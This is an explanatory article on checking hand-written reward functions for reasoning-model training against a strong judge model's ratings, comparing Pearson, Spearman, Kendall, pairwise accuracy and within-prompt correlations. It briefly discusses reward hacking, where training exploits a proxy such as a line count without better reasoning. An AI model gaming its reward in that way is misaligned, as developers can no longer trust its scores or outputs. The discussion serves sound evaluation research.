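# Validating a hand-designed reward against a strong model's judgments

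## Hand-designed rewards for reasoning and why they are checked against a judge

A hand-designed reward is a scoring rule that developers write, usually as a few lines of code, to train a language model. When the aim is better reasoning, the rule often scores features of the written reasoning that a short program can measure, such as whether it appears in the right place, how many steps it has, and how much of it is repetition. These features are at best signs of good reasoning, so careful developers test the rule before they train on it. They score a sample of written reasoning with the rule, have a strong language model rate the same texts, and compute the correlation between the two sets of scores. The correlation is often moderate, which leaves open how strongly it supports using the rule.

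### How a score trains a model

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores, whereas ordinary training uses examples to imitate. In each round, the model receives a prompt, such as a school word problem, and writes its reasoning, called the *trace*, and an answer. A reward function gives this output a score. An update then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring outputs less likely, and the updated model generates new outputs in the next round. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, meaning the model viewed as a probability distribution over possible outputs.

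Much recent work on reasoning uses an update rule called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of G outputs for the same prompt, and the update depends on each output's advantage, which is its reward measured against the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here r_i is the reward of output i, r̄ is the average of the group's G rewards, and std(r) is their standard deviation. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The full rule also limits the size of each update and penalises drift from a fixed reference model. Only differences in reward within the group matter, so points that every output earns cancel out, and the model learns nothing from a prompt on which all outputs earn the same reward.

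### What an answer-only reward leaves unscored

The simplest reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, class this as an outcome-level reward, meaning that every step of the output gets zero except the last, which gets the reward for the whole output. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods, rule-based rewards of this kind became prominent because of the success of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The paper on that model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a reward with two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for the required format.

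Suppose a group of four outputs has two correct answers and two wrong ones. The mean reward is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If one of the correct outputs reasons soundly and the other makes two errors that happen to cancel, both still get +1. *Good Reasoning Makes Good Demonstrations* (Mei, Lv and colleagues, 2026) starts from the concern that training on answers alone may reinforce flawed traces that reached the right answer by chance.

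How often a correct answer comes with flawed reasoning depends on the task. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models solve 79 hard physics questions and found a reasoning error in 24 of the 154 traces that ended in the correct answer, about 16%. They counted any false claim as an error, even one in an approach that the trace later dropped, so some of these traces may still contain a good argument. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that correct answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and attributes this to the huge number of possible solutions, since bad reasoning seldom leads to the correct one. In the same study, models that had to pick the better of two responses often picked correctly but justified the pick badly. This fits the explanation,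 since a guess between two options is right half the time.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that answer-only rewards improve reasoning without scoring it. They assume that a sound trace reaches the correct answer with probability α and an unsound one with a lower probability β. They prove that in large groups sound traces then have a positive expected advantage and unsound traces a negative one. If half of the traces are sound, α is 0.9 and β is 0.3, their formula gives average advantages of +0.61 and −0.61. However, an unsound trace that reaches the correct answer still gets +0.82 in this example, the same as a sound trace that does, and the pressure toward sound reasoning approaches zero as β approaches α. Developers who care about the reasoning as well as correct answers therefore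 add something that scores the reasoning. *Judge Before Answer* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that checking both format and answer cannot ensure that the reasoning is sound.

### What a hand-designed reward looks like

*GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026) lists the components of a typical hand-designed reward. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, a correct answer earns 2.0 points. An output also earns 0.5 if it has all the required tags (markers that separate the reasoning from the answer), 0.5 if it follows the expected structure, 0.5 if it contains a numeric answer, and 0.1 each for a non-empty reasoning block and a non-empty answer block. A wrong answer that meets all the other criteria therefore earns 1.7 of the 3.7 possible points.

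Other rules score the reasoning more directly. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had a language model propose 50 reward functions and trained a small model on each, always in addition to fixed checks of format and answer. Although a language model wrote these functions, they are short, readable code, like hand-written rules. The function that gave the best result counts the non-empty lines in the reasoning block, so it rewards three lines of nonsense as much as three lines of algebra.

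Similar pieces appear in projects that otherwise have little in common: *SATQuest* (2025) on logic problems, *CLR-voyance* (2026) on hospital decisions, *ReasonXL* (2026) on reasoning in German, French, Italian and Spanish, and *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026).

| Feature | Rule and points | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tags | 0.25 for each of four tags that appears exactly once | *SATQuest* |
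| Order | 0.1 for opening the reasoning block, 0.3 for closing it properly, 0.1 for a boxed answer, 0.5 more if the reasoning ends before the answer | *ReasonXL* |
| Length | 1 for correct format, on condition that the reasoning has at least 100 characters | *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* |
| Steps | min(1, k/3), where k counts step markers such as numbered items and transition words | *CLR-voyance* |
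| Lines | 3.0 for three or more lines, 2.0 for two, 1.0 for one, −1.0 for a missing block | Ahmadi and colleagues |
| Repetition | minus the share of three-word sequences that repeat earlier ones | *CLR-voyance* |

Each rule has a reason. The 100-character minimum, for example, blocks the shortcut of writing almost nothing before answering. But no score in the table depends on whether the argument is correct. A trace that numbers its steps, avoids repetition and closes every tag can still divide where it should multiply.

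### Why developers do not simply train on the judge

A developer could instead use a learned reward model, a network trained on many labelled examples to predict human preferences or some measure of quality, or have a strong general model grade every output during training. *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation* (2026) uses Claude Opus 4.5 to mark each piece of business advice yes or no on one safety question and ten quality criteria. Unsafe advice scores zero, and other advice scores the fraction of the ten criteria that it meets. The reward still includes hand-written terms. Output that a program cannot parse gets a flat −0.5, and overlong reasoning gets a penalty of up to 0.2, because in early runs the reasoning grew until the output format collapsed. *Vero* (2026) similarly combines a model's marks from 1 to 10 for open-ended tasks with a format reward and a length penalty.

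Using the judge itself as the reward would be expensive. A run of 1,000 updates, with 64 prompts per update and 8 outputs per prompt, needs 512,000 grades from the judge, whereas a validation needs a few thousand, once. Counting lines half a million times costs almost nothing and doesn't delay training. The formula is also easy to inspect, and Ahmadi and colleagues stress that their rewards remain Python code that practitioners can audit and change. Kim and Yang (2026) similarly object in *TRACE* that a judge is a black box whose score seldom shows which step of the reasoning was wrong.

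Some formulas take a lot of compute, though. Mei and colleagues score a trace by how much it helps the model reproduce good solutions to other problems when used as a worked example. Scoring about 12,000 traces against 100 such solutions took roughly 80 hours on H800 chips. For training, they used a method that needs less compute and favours high-scoring traces without computing the score.

Another reason DeepSeek's developers used rules instead of learned reward models for reasoning tasks, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, is that large-scale training tends to exploit the models' errors. The earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calls rule-based validation resistant to manipulation. This argument works for rules that measure something close to what the developer wants, such as comparing an answer with the known solution or running code against tests. It doesn't work for a rule that counts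 lines, which training can still exploit.

### From the formula to the quality it stands for

The line counter is a *proxy reward*, or *proxy* for short: a hand-designed score that stands in for the quality the designer wants. That quality is the *target*, and nothing measures it perfectly. The nearest thing to a measurement is *expert judgement*, ratings by qualified people. Experts are slow and expensive, so in practice a *judge* takes their place, a strong model whose ratings of traces serve as the reference. The result is a chain:

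proxy → judge → expert judgement → target

A validation against a judge measures the link between proxy and judge. The rest is assumption until somebody measures it too.

A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. A value of 1 means they do so perfectly, 0 means they show no such tendency, and −1 means that one falls as the other rises. Correlation does not depend on the scale of the scores, so a proxy that runs from 0 to 3 can correlate perfectly with a judge's marks from 1 to 5.

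Mei and colleagues' check illustrates the usual procedure. They took traces that had all reached correct answers, 12,251 from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 16,910 from a 7-billion-parameter model, and had DeepSeek-V3.2 rate the reasoning from 1 to 5. Their score correlated with the ratings at 0.405 and 0.444, while trace length, a much simpler proxy, correlated at −0.147 and −0.161. They also report a supporting human evaluation, which is evidence about a different part of the validation.

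*Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini's ratings of reasoning traces correlated at 0.73 with those of human annotators, in a study with 500 labelled samples. Agreement between two model judges cannot replace this comparison with human ratings. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) asked several models whether a summary was attributable to its source article. Two of them gave the same verdict 89% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among human raters, yet none of the prompted models reached a correlation above 0.50 with the human ratings. Human ratings also have limits. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed about 86% of the time on whether a trace contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error.

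Even if the proxy agrees fairly well with the judge, and the judge with experts, the proxy may still agree poorly with experts. It may track biases of the judge that experts do not share, such as one toward long answers.

### Three claims that lean on one number

Developers can cite a correlation of 0.4 with the judge in support of three different claims. The weakest is that higher proxy scores tend to go with higher judged quality on the sampled traces. The coefficient measures only this association, and only for those prompts, that policy and that judge.

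Testing whether the proxy picks the better of several traces requires comparing traces for the same prompt. A correlation across different prompts could arise for other reasons, for instance because traces on easy prompts are both tidier and better. Comparisons within a prompt matter for *best-of-n*, where the model writes n outputs for a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. They also matter for GRPO, where a small difference in score can have a large effect. If four outputs all earn 1 point for a correct answer and the proxy gives one of them an extra 0.1, that output's advantage is +1.73 and the others get −0.58. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the extra 0.1 produces a larger advantage than a correct answer did in the earlier group with two right and two wrong.

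The strongest claim is that the proxy is safe to train on. Training changes the traces, so the validation sample soon stops representing what the model produces. The changes favour whatever raises the proxy, whether or not the reasoning improves, which is the concern behind the term "reward hacking". The proxy's scale also matters, because multiplying it by ten doesn't change its correlation with the judge but can make it outweigh the points for a correct answer when the two are added together.

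Kim and Yang tested something close to each of the three claims in separate experiments. Their score, TRACE, labels each sentence of the reasoning by its role in an argument, such as claim, evidence or hedge, and applies fixed rules to the sequence. Over seven models and 39 benchmarks, it correlated at 0.74 with accuracy, which is different from judged quality. The other two results could not have been inferred from this correlation. On the mathematics part of a benchmark of pairwise comparisons, TRACE agreed with a model judge 64% of the time, where chance agreement is 50%. As a training reward on GSM8K, it brought a gain of 9.9% over the starting model and beat rewards for accuracy alone.

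Rules that sound sensible can also make training go badly. Three of the 50 functions that Ahmadi and colleagues tried badly damaged the model, including one meant to keep the reasoning within a range of lengths. The model trained with that function had an F1 of 0.172 (a score from 0 to 1 that combines correct answers with readable output), against 0.609 for the fixed checks alone. They blame heavy penalties that dominated training before the policy had produced any behaviour worth rewarding. The damage can also be subtler, as in the GSM8K runs of Ghosh and colleagues, where the model with the highest reward was not the most accurate. They concluded that their reward was "not a fully reliable proxy" for accuracy.

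*Sailing by the Stars* cites a finding that random and even incorrect rewards can work as well as correct ones for some models, including Qwen2.5-Math. If so, a rise in accuracy after training on a proxy is weak evidence that the proxy measures reasoning.

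## Choosing the correlation measure

Kim and Yang reported one result as a correlation of 0.74 and another as 64% agreement on pairs. These figures aren't directly comparable because they measure different things. "Correlation" can also refer to several coefficients, and the same five traces can score 1 on one and 0.72 on another. A developer who reports a correlation therefore needs to name the coefficient and choose one that suits how the proxy will be used.

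Researchers in machine translation ran into these problems early. They rely on automatic scores for translations, called metrics, and since 2007 the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has held a yearly contest that ranks metrics by how well they match human ratings. Gehrmann argues that metrics and reward models do much the same job, since both score the quality of generated text, and that the two fields repeat each other's mistakes because they seldom read each other's work. WMT's organisers replaced Spearman's coefficient with Pearson's in 2014, according to *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020). For single translations, they used four versions of Kendall's coefficient between 2010 and 2022, according to *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023).

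### Straight lines, ranks and outliers

For n traces with proxy scores x and judge ratings y, Pearson's r is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

A trace adds a large positive amount to the numerator of Pearson's r if its two scores are both far above their averages or both far below them. The coefficient measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Spearman's ρ applies the same formula to ranks. The lowest score gets rank 1, the next gets 2, and tied scores each get the average of the ranks they would have occupied. ρ measures how closely the two rankings match, even if the relationship between the scores is not a straight line.

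Suppose the judge rates five traces 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the proxy scores them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100. Both rank the traces in the same order, so Spearman's ρ is 1, but Pearson's r is only 0.72 because no straight line passes near all five points. If the proxy is only used to rank traces, the score of 100 does no harm, and r understates how well the proxy works.

An outlier can also make a useless proxy look good. Suppose the judge rates four traces 3, 4, 3 and 4, and the proxy scores them 5, 5, 6 and 6. Here r is 0. Adding one degenerate trace, such as an empty reasoning block, with a rating of 1 and a score of 0 raises r to 0.89. Spearman's ρ also rises, to 0.56, because the new trace is a fifth of the sample. In a larger sample, the outlier barely affects ρ but still raises r. With 25 copies of each original trace and one degenerate trace, r is 0.33 and ρ is 0.04. The proxy's scores don't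 separate 3s from 4s, but its low score for one empty trace among 101 produces a Pearson correlation that many readers would call moderate.

Mathur and colleagues found the same effect in WMT's 2019 data, where each point is a whole translation system. Across 22 English–German systems, the metric YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with human scores, and −0.01 without two outliers. For BLEU, the most widely used metric, the correlation on English–Kazakh fell from 0.85 to 0.58 when they removed two of the eleven systems. An outlier can also lower the correlation. On Gujarati–English, removing one of the eleven systems raised YiSi-2's correlation from −0.57 to 0.82.

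That last case is a warning against deleting outliers and reporting only what remains, since a metric that gives a bad system a high score has made a real mistake. Mathur and colleagues therefore look for outliers in the human scores alone. They measure how far each score s lies from the median, in units of a robust spread:

$$z = \frac{s-\text{median}(s)}{1.483 \times \text{median}(|s-\text{median}(s)|)}$$

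They drop a system if z is above 2.5 or below −2.5. This rule suits continuous scores but works poorly with a judge that uses only five grades. In the sample of 101 traces above, the degenerate trace has a z of −1.35 on the judge's scale, so it stays in the sample. If more than half of the traces get the same rating, the denominator of z is zero and the rule can't be applied. A developer with such a judge does better to define degenerate traces in advance (empty, cut off, impossible to parse) and report both coefficients with and without them.

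### Pairs and ties

Kendall's coefficient compares traces two at a time. A pair is concordant if proxy and judge place the same trace higher, and discordant if they place different ones higher. Let C and D be the numbers of such pairs, T_p the number of pairs tied only in the proxy, T_j the number tied only in the judge, and T_pj the number tied in both. The common version, tau-b, is

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_j)(C+D+T_p)}}$$

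Without ties, Kendall's tau-b is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Pairwise accuracy is the share in the right order, so a tau-b of 0.4 means an accuracy of 70%. Pearson's r doesn't convert directly to accuracy, but if proxy and judge scores follow a joint normal distribution, an r of 0.40 corresponds to a tau-b of 0.26 and an accuracy of 63%. If Kim and Yang's pairs were random draws from such scores, their 64% accuracy would correspond to an r of about 0.43. A "moderate" correlation in this range means that the proxy picks the better of two traces a little under two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time by chance.

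A judge that rates from 1 to 5 produces many ties, and so do people. *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (2024) reports an average tie proportion of 0.557 for human ratings on fixed scales and a similar proportion for GPT-4. Among hand-designed proxies, a count of format tags often ties because it takes only a few values, whereas a repetition penalty almost never ties. Deutsch and colleagues found the same split among translation metrics. Those trained to output a decimal number tied on at most 1.3% of pairs, while one that prompted GPT-4 for a score tied on 47% to 70%, depending on the languages.

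They objected that no existing version of Kendall's coefficient gives a metric credit for a correct tie, and proposed a pairwise accuracy that does:

$$\text{acc}_{eq} = \frac{C+T_{pj}}{C+D+T_p+T_j+T_{pj}}$$

For example, a judge rates six traces 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5. Proxy A scores them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, in the same order. Proxy B scores them 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2, so it separates the worst trace from the rest but ties the best with the middle four. The judge's ratings are tied in six of the 15 pairs and differ in the other nine.

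| Measure | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| tau-b | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Pairs in the right order, of the nine that the judge separates | 9 | 5 |
| Pairwise accuracy with credit for ties | 0.60 | 0.73 |

Tau-b is nearly the same for the two proxies, while the new accuracy is higher for B. Which proxy is better depends on the use. A is better for a developer who keeps only the top-scoring trace, because it always ranks the trace rated 5 first. B ties that trace with four others, so picking among the tied traces at random finds it one time in five. As a GRPO reward, however, A gives the four equally rated traces advantages from −0.88 to +0.88, so training would favor some of them over others even though the judge rated them the same. B gives those four the same advantage. It's also possible that the judge's scale is too coarse and that an expert would separate the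 four traces just as A does. A correlation with the judge's ratings can't show whether this is the case.

Anyone who reports Deutsch and colleagues' accuracy measure should also report the result for a constant scorer, which gives every translation the same score. On English–German data, where 53% of the pairs were ties, the constant scorer reached 0.534 and the best real metric reached 0.605.

The best metric's figure also depends on tie calibration. Since decimal scores almost never tie, Deutsch and colleagues treat two scores as tied when they differ by less than a threshold, and choose the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on the data being evaluated. A threshold chosen on one year's data worked about as well on another's for English–German but not for Chinese–English, where they attribute the failure to a change in the share of ties, from 23% in one year to 41% in the next. *Feeding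 Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) cites later work that found such calibration unreliable. For a proxy check, it seems safer to publish the raw counts of C, D and the three kinds of tie, so that readers can compute any version of the measure.

Ties cause another problem when researchers compute a coefficient for each prompt and average the results. If a proxy gives every trace for a prompt the same score, the coefficient is zero divided by zero, and researchers usually leave that prompt out. Deutsch and colleagues rounded one metric's scores into a few coarse buckets, and its average correlation rose by a large margin because the hardest groups dropped out. Omitted groups also affected the contest, where MaTESe beat Metric-X by 0.281 to 0.270 on tau-b, but MaTESe's average covered 773 source texts and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 texts, Metric-X scored higher than MaTESe, at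 0.296. A format reward can have this problem too, because after a little training every trace for a prompt may earn full marks. Researchers should report how many prompts the average leaves out.

### References that are only yes or no

Sometimes the judge or the expert only marks whether a trace contains an error. Pearson's coefficient still works if sound traces count as 1 and flawed ones as 0, and statisticians then call it the point-biserial correlation:

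$$r_{pb} = \frac{M_1-M_0}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The point-biserial coefficient is r = ((M₁ − M₀) / s) × √(p(1 − p)), where M₁ and M₀ are the average proxy scores of sound and flawed traces, s is the standard deviation of all scores, and p is the share of sound traces. It measures how far apart the two averages are, but it also depends on p, so a proxy that detects rare errors perfectly can have a coefficient that looks mediocre. For example, if 100 traces have the scores 1 to 100 and the lowest fifty are flawed, the coefficient is 0.87. If only the lowest ten are flawed, it is 0.52, although the proxy separates sound from flawed traces perfectly in both cases. Tau-b drops from 0.71 to 0.43 in the same two cases.

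This is why Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, a suite of automatic scores for step-by-step reasoning, chose Somers' D over Kendall's coefficient. With X as the marker for an error and Y as the score, they compute

$$D(Y|X) = \frac{\tau(X,Y)}{\tau(X,X)}$$

The denominator is the highest value the numerator could reach given the share of flawed traces. Dividing by it gives D, which depends only on pairs of one sound and one flawed trace. D is the share of those pairs in which the sound trace scores higher, minus the share in which it scores lower. With the sign chosen so that high scores mean sound reasoning, D reaches its maximum of 1 in both examples above.

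On human-annotated solutions to GSM8K problems, the best group of ROSCOE scores reached a D of 0.64. This is equivalent to ranking the sound solution above the flawed one in about 82% of pairs, if ties count as half. Golovneva and colleagues sorted errors into types such as arithmetic mistakes, repetition and missing steps, and reported the highest D over all types. The 0.64 therefore applies to the type of error that the scores detect best, and the D for flawed reasoning in general is probably lower.

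### Agreement is a separate matter

None of these measures depends on whether proxy and judge give the same number. Suppose the judge rates three traces 1, 2 and 3, and the proxy, always two points too high, gives 3, 4 and 5. Every correlation is 1, and so is the pairwise accuracy with credit for ties. Agreement measures behave very differently. Cohen's kappa compares the observed share of identical ratings, p_o, with the share p_e that would arise by chance if each rater kept its own mix of ratings:

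$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is 0 and p_e is 1/9, so kappa is −0.13. The concordance coefficient works for continuous scores. It lowers the correlation when the two sets differ in average or in spread:

$$\rho_c = \frac{2 s_{xy}}{s_x^2+s_y^2+(\bar{x}-\bar{y})^2}$$

In this formula s_xy is the covariance, and s_x² and s_y² are the variances. It gives 0.25.

The two extra points are harmless for most uses of a proxy. GRPO removes them when it subtracts the group's average, and they don't change which trace ranks first. A proxy that runs from 0 to 3 could not agree with a judge's marks from 1 to 5 anyway. Agreement matters when a decision depends on the exact score, for example when someone keeps only traces rated 4 or higher as training data. It also matters when a judge replaces a human rater on the same scale, because a lenient judge would accept traces that the human would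 reject.

In Gehrmann's test of summary ratings, GPT-4o and GPT-5 both correlated at 0.47 with the human verdicts, but GPT-4o matched them 73.3% of the time and GPT-5 70.2%. This can happen with yes-or-no verdicts when one model gives more yes verdicts than the other, because correlation, unlike accuracy, adjusts for each model's overall rate of yes verdicts.

### Matching the measure to the use

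Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the scores. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring of eight traces gets the same trace whether its lead is 0.01 or 50, so Spearman's coefficient, Kendall's, or pairwise accuracy on traces for the same prompt is enough. These measures are also enough for training methods that use only pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO).

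In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues tested which measures of a reward model predict how well a language model trained with it performs. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model by DPO with nine different reward models, then collected 12,190 blind human votes comparing the trained models. Pairwise accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor, while Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients had almost no predictive value. For example, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B reached a Spearman coefficient of 0.95 on hard prompts but chose the better response in only 57% of pairs. The model trained with it was rated 1173, compared with 1178 for the untrained model. InternLM2-7B-Reward had a lower Spearman coefficient (0.76) but a higher accuracy (62%), and training with it raised the rating to 1204.

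This is weaker evidence against rank coefficients than it looks. Frick and colleagues computed them on rankings of whole language models, after averaging over many responses, but computed pairwise accuracy on single responses. A reward model can rank twenty language models accurately by general quality and still choose badly between two answers to one question, and training depends on the choice between answers. This difference may well explain the result, and a Spearman coefficient on traces for one prompt could have worked well.

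GRPO also uses the size of the differences. It standardises the rewards in a group just as Pearson's formula standardises scores. For one group of G traces it follows that

$$r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i^{\text{proxy}} A_i^{\text{judge}}$$

where the two advantages are those that each trace would get if the proxy, or the judge, were the whole reward. So within a single prompt, Pearson's r measures how closely an update on the proxy resembles an update on the judge. A rank coefficient misses this. With judge ratings 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and proxy scores 1, 2, 3, 4, 100, the order is perfect, but the proxy gives the fourth trace an advantage of −0.46 and the judge would give it +0.71. Training on the proxy would make the second-best trace less likely.

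Averaging the per-prompt coefficients gives every prompt the same weight, even one whose traces hardly differ in score. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, Dilanni and Deutsch (2025) see this as a defect because when all translations of a sentence are perfect except one with a trivial error, dividing by the tiny spread in scores turns that error into an extreme outlier. They instead take the difference in score for every pair of translations of the same sentence, pool the differences from all sentences, and compute one Pearson correlation on them, so large differences count for more than small ones. With equal numbers of traces per prompt, this equals the within-prompt correlation, which is computed on all traces together after subtracting each prompt's average score.

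The plain average of per-prompt coefficients is oversensitive, but this is arguably an advantage for GRPO, whose training rule also divides by the group's spread and is oversensitive in the same way. The pooled version suits an update that subtracts the group's average but doesn't divide by its spread.

Dilanni and Deutsch's comparison included a few metrics that WMT had deliberately handicapped as a test. One scored translations without access to the original sentences, so it could detect clumsy wording but could not check accuracy. It ranked 6th of 26 by accuracy with ties and 16th by the pooled difference correlation. The reason seems to be that counting pairs gives trivial differences the same weight as serious ones, and small errors of style are common. A reward that counts lines and tags has the same handicap, since it never compares the reasoning with the problem. Part of the case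 for the pooled measure rests on the premise that such a metric ought to rank low, but a separate test also supports it. When human raters scored the same English–German translations again, the two new rounds ranked 1st and 2nd among all metrics by the pooled measure, and 5th and 8th by accuracy with ties. As usual with Pearson's formula, a single extreme score can distort the pooled measure, so Dilanni and Deutsch suggest inspecting the data and clipping such scores.

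### How precise the figure is

A coefficient from a sample is an estimate. For Pearson's r the standard interval uses Fisher's transformation, which turns r into a quantity with a nearly normal distribution:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

With r = 0.40 and 100 independent traces, z is 0.424 and its standard error is 0.102. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side of z and converting back to r gives a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.55, which ranges from close to no useful relation to a respectable one. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 on each side takes about 1,100 independent traces. The interval is even wider for small samples of models. The highest correlation between accuracy and the training outcome that Frick and colleagues report is 0.80, and with nine trained models its 95% interval runs from 0.29 to 0.96.

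The traces are usually not independent, because developers tend to sample several for each prompt. Ten attempts at one algebra problem share its difficulty, its typical mistakes and often whole passages of text, so the tenth adds much less information than a first attempt at a new problem. Survey statisticians roughly correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of traces per prompt and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between prompts. If the 100 traces are ten attempts at each of ten problems and ρ is 0.3, the sample is equivalent to about 27 independent traces, and the interval around 0.40 widens to between 0.02 and 0.68.

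Resampling by prompt avoids the need to guess ρ. The developer draws prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original sample, and includes all the traces of a prompt each time it is drawn. They compute the coefficient on this new sample, repeat the process a few thousand times, and use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the interval. Drawing single traces instead would break up the groups and make the interval too narrow. Ten prompts are too few even for this method. If many prompts come from one template, the template is the right unit to draw.

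Two proxies tested on the same traces have correlated errors, so the difference between them needs its own test. WMT uses Williams's test, which accounts for the correlation between the two metrics. With several traces per prompt, a developer can compute both coefficients on each resample and look at the interval of the difference. Pairwise accuracy has a related weakness when it compares averages, because it counts a difference that could be noise as much as a clear one. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) proposes a soft version of pairwise accuracy that accounts for statistical significance, and finds it more stable with fewer systems or fewer human ratings.

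### A correlation of 0.99 that validates nothing

Even the right coefficient with a narrow interval doesn't validate a reward if the reference isn't independent of it. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the group that searched over 50 reward functions, is a useful example. The group trained a 14-billion-parameter model to answer questions about heart problems. Each question comes with a list of criteria, such as advising emergency care for chest pain, and each criterion carries points. A judge model decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The rubric score s, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the points earned for desirable features divided by the maximum.

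The rewards are formulas applied to these verdicts. The "hybrid" reward is 15 times s, minus a penalty for undesirable content, plus 5 points for a perfect answer. The "complexity-aware" reward subtracts a penalty from s, raises the result to the power 1.2 and adds a bonus for questions with many criteria. Over 6,000 answers, the Pearson correlation with s was 0.975 for the hybrid reward, 0.990 for the complexity-aware reward, 0.953 for a variant called "neural" and 1.000 for a linear variant.

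Correlations like these follow largely from the algebra. If s is spread evenly between 0 and 1, s to the power 1.2 correlates with s at 0.998, and even s squared correlates at 0.97. The coefficients could have been close to 1 even if the judge had tossed a coin for every criterion. They show that the formulas preserve most of the rubric score, but they don't show whether that score reflects good medical advice. Ahmadi and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and list the correlations with averages and standard deviations to compare the shapes of the rewards. But a reader who saw "r = 0.99 with judged quality" in a summary could easily mistake it for a validation.

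The correlations are also a poor guide to training results. The complexity-aware and hybrid rewards raised accuracy on 500 test questions from 0.362 to 0.502 and 0.498, a difference between the two that is well within chance. The neural reward, whose correlation was 0.953, brought no significant improvement over the starting model (p = 0.38). A pass-or-fail reward built from the same verdicts gave points to only 21 of the 6,000 answers, so in nearly every group every answer would score zero and GRPO would have nothing to learn from.

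To validate such a reward, one must compare it with ratings that played no part in computing it. In the study, a clinician reviewed 56 answers from the model trained on the complexity-aware reward and found 61% of them acceptable, but this doesn't show whether the clinician preferred answers with higher rewards. The ratings are public, so anyone who scores the same answers with the reward could calculate the correlation. With only 56 answers, though, a correlation of 0.40 would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.60.

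## How the choice of prompts and traces sets the number

Suppose a developer tests a proxy on two prompts with three traces each. The judge rates the traces 1, 2 and 3 for the first prompt and 8, 9 and 10 for the second. The proxy scores the same traces 3, 2 and 1, and 10, 9 and 8. Pearson's r over all six traces is 0.90, but within each prompt the proxy reverses the judge's order. A developer who kept the proxy's top-scoring trace for each prompt would therefore keep the one the judge rated lowest.

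The 0.90 is the *global correlation*, computed over all traces across all prompts. The *within-prompt correlation*, computed after subtracting each prompt's average score, is −1. The two differ so much because both sets of scores are far higher on the second prompt. A developer who samples only one trace per prompt can't compute the within-prompt correlation, so they can't detect the problem.

### Prompt average and remainder

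Each score is the average for its prompt plus a remainder. For trace i of prompt x, with proxy score p and judge rating j,

$$p_{x,i} = \bar{p}_x + e_{x,i}, \qquad j_{x,i} = \bar{j}_x + f_{x,i}$$

The remainders for a prompt add up to zero, so the terms of the covariance that multiply an average by a remainder cancel. This leaves the covariance of the averages plus the covariance of the remainders. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

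$$r_{\text{global}} = r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{b_p b_j} + r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-b_p)(1-b_j)}$$

where r_between is the correlation of the prompt averages, and b_p and b_j are the shares of the proxy's and the judge's variance that come from differences between prompts. In the example both shares are 0.95, so the global correlation is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

The error can also go the other way. If the proxy scores the traces 8, 9, 10 on the first prompt and 1, 2, 3 on the second, the within-prompt correlation is 1 and the global correlation is −0.90. A line counter could plausibly behave a little like this. Hard problems need longer solutions, and a judge may rate them lower because more of them contain mistakes, even if the longer of two traces on the same problem is usually better.

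GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, uses only the remainder. Putting the split into the advantage formula gives

$$A_i = \frac{(\bar{p}_x + e_{x,i}) - \bar{p}_x}{\text{std}(e_{x,1},\dots,e_{x,G})} = \frac{e_{x,i}}{\text{std}(e_{x,1},\dots,e_{x,G})}$$

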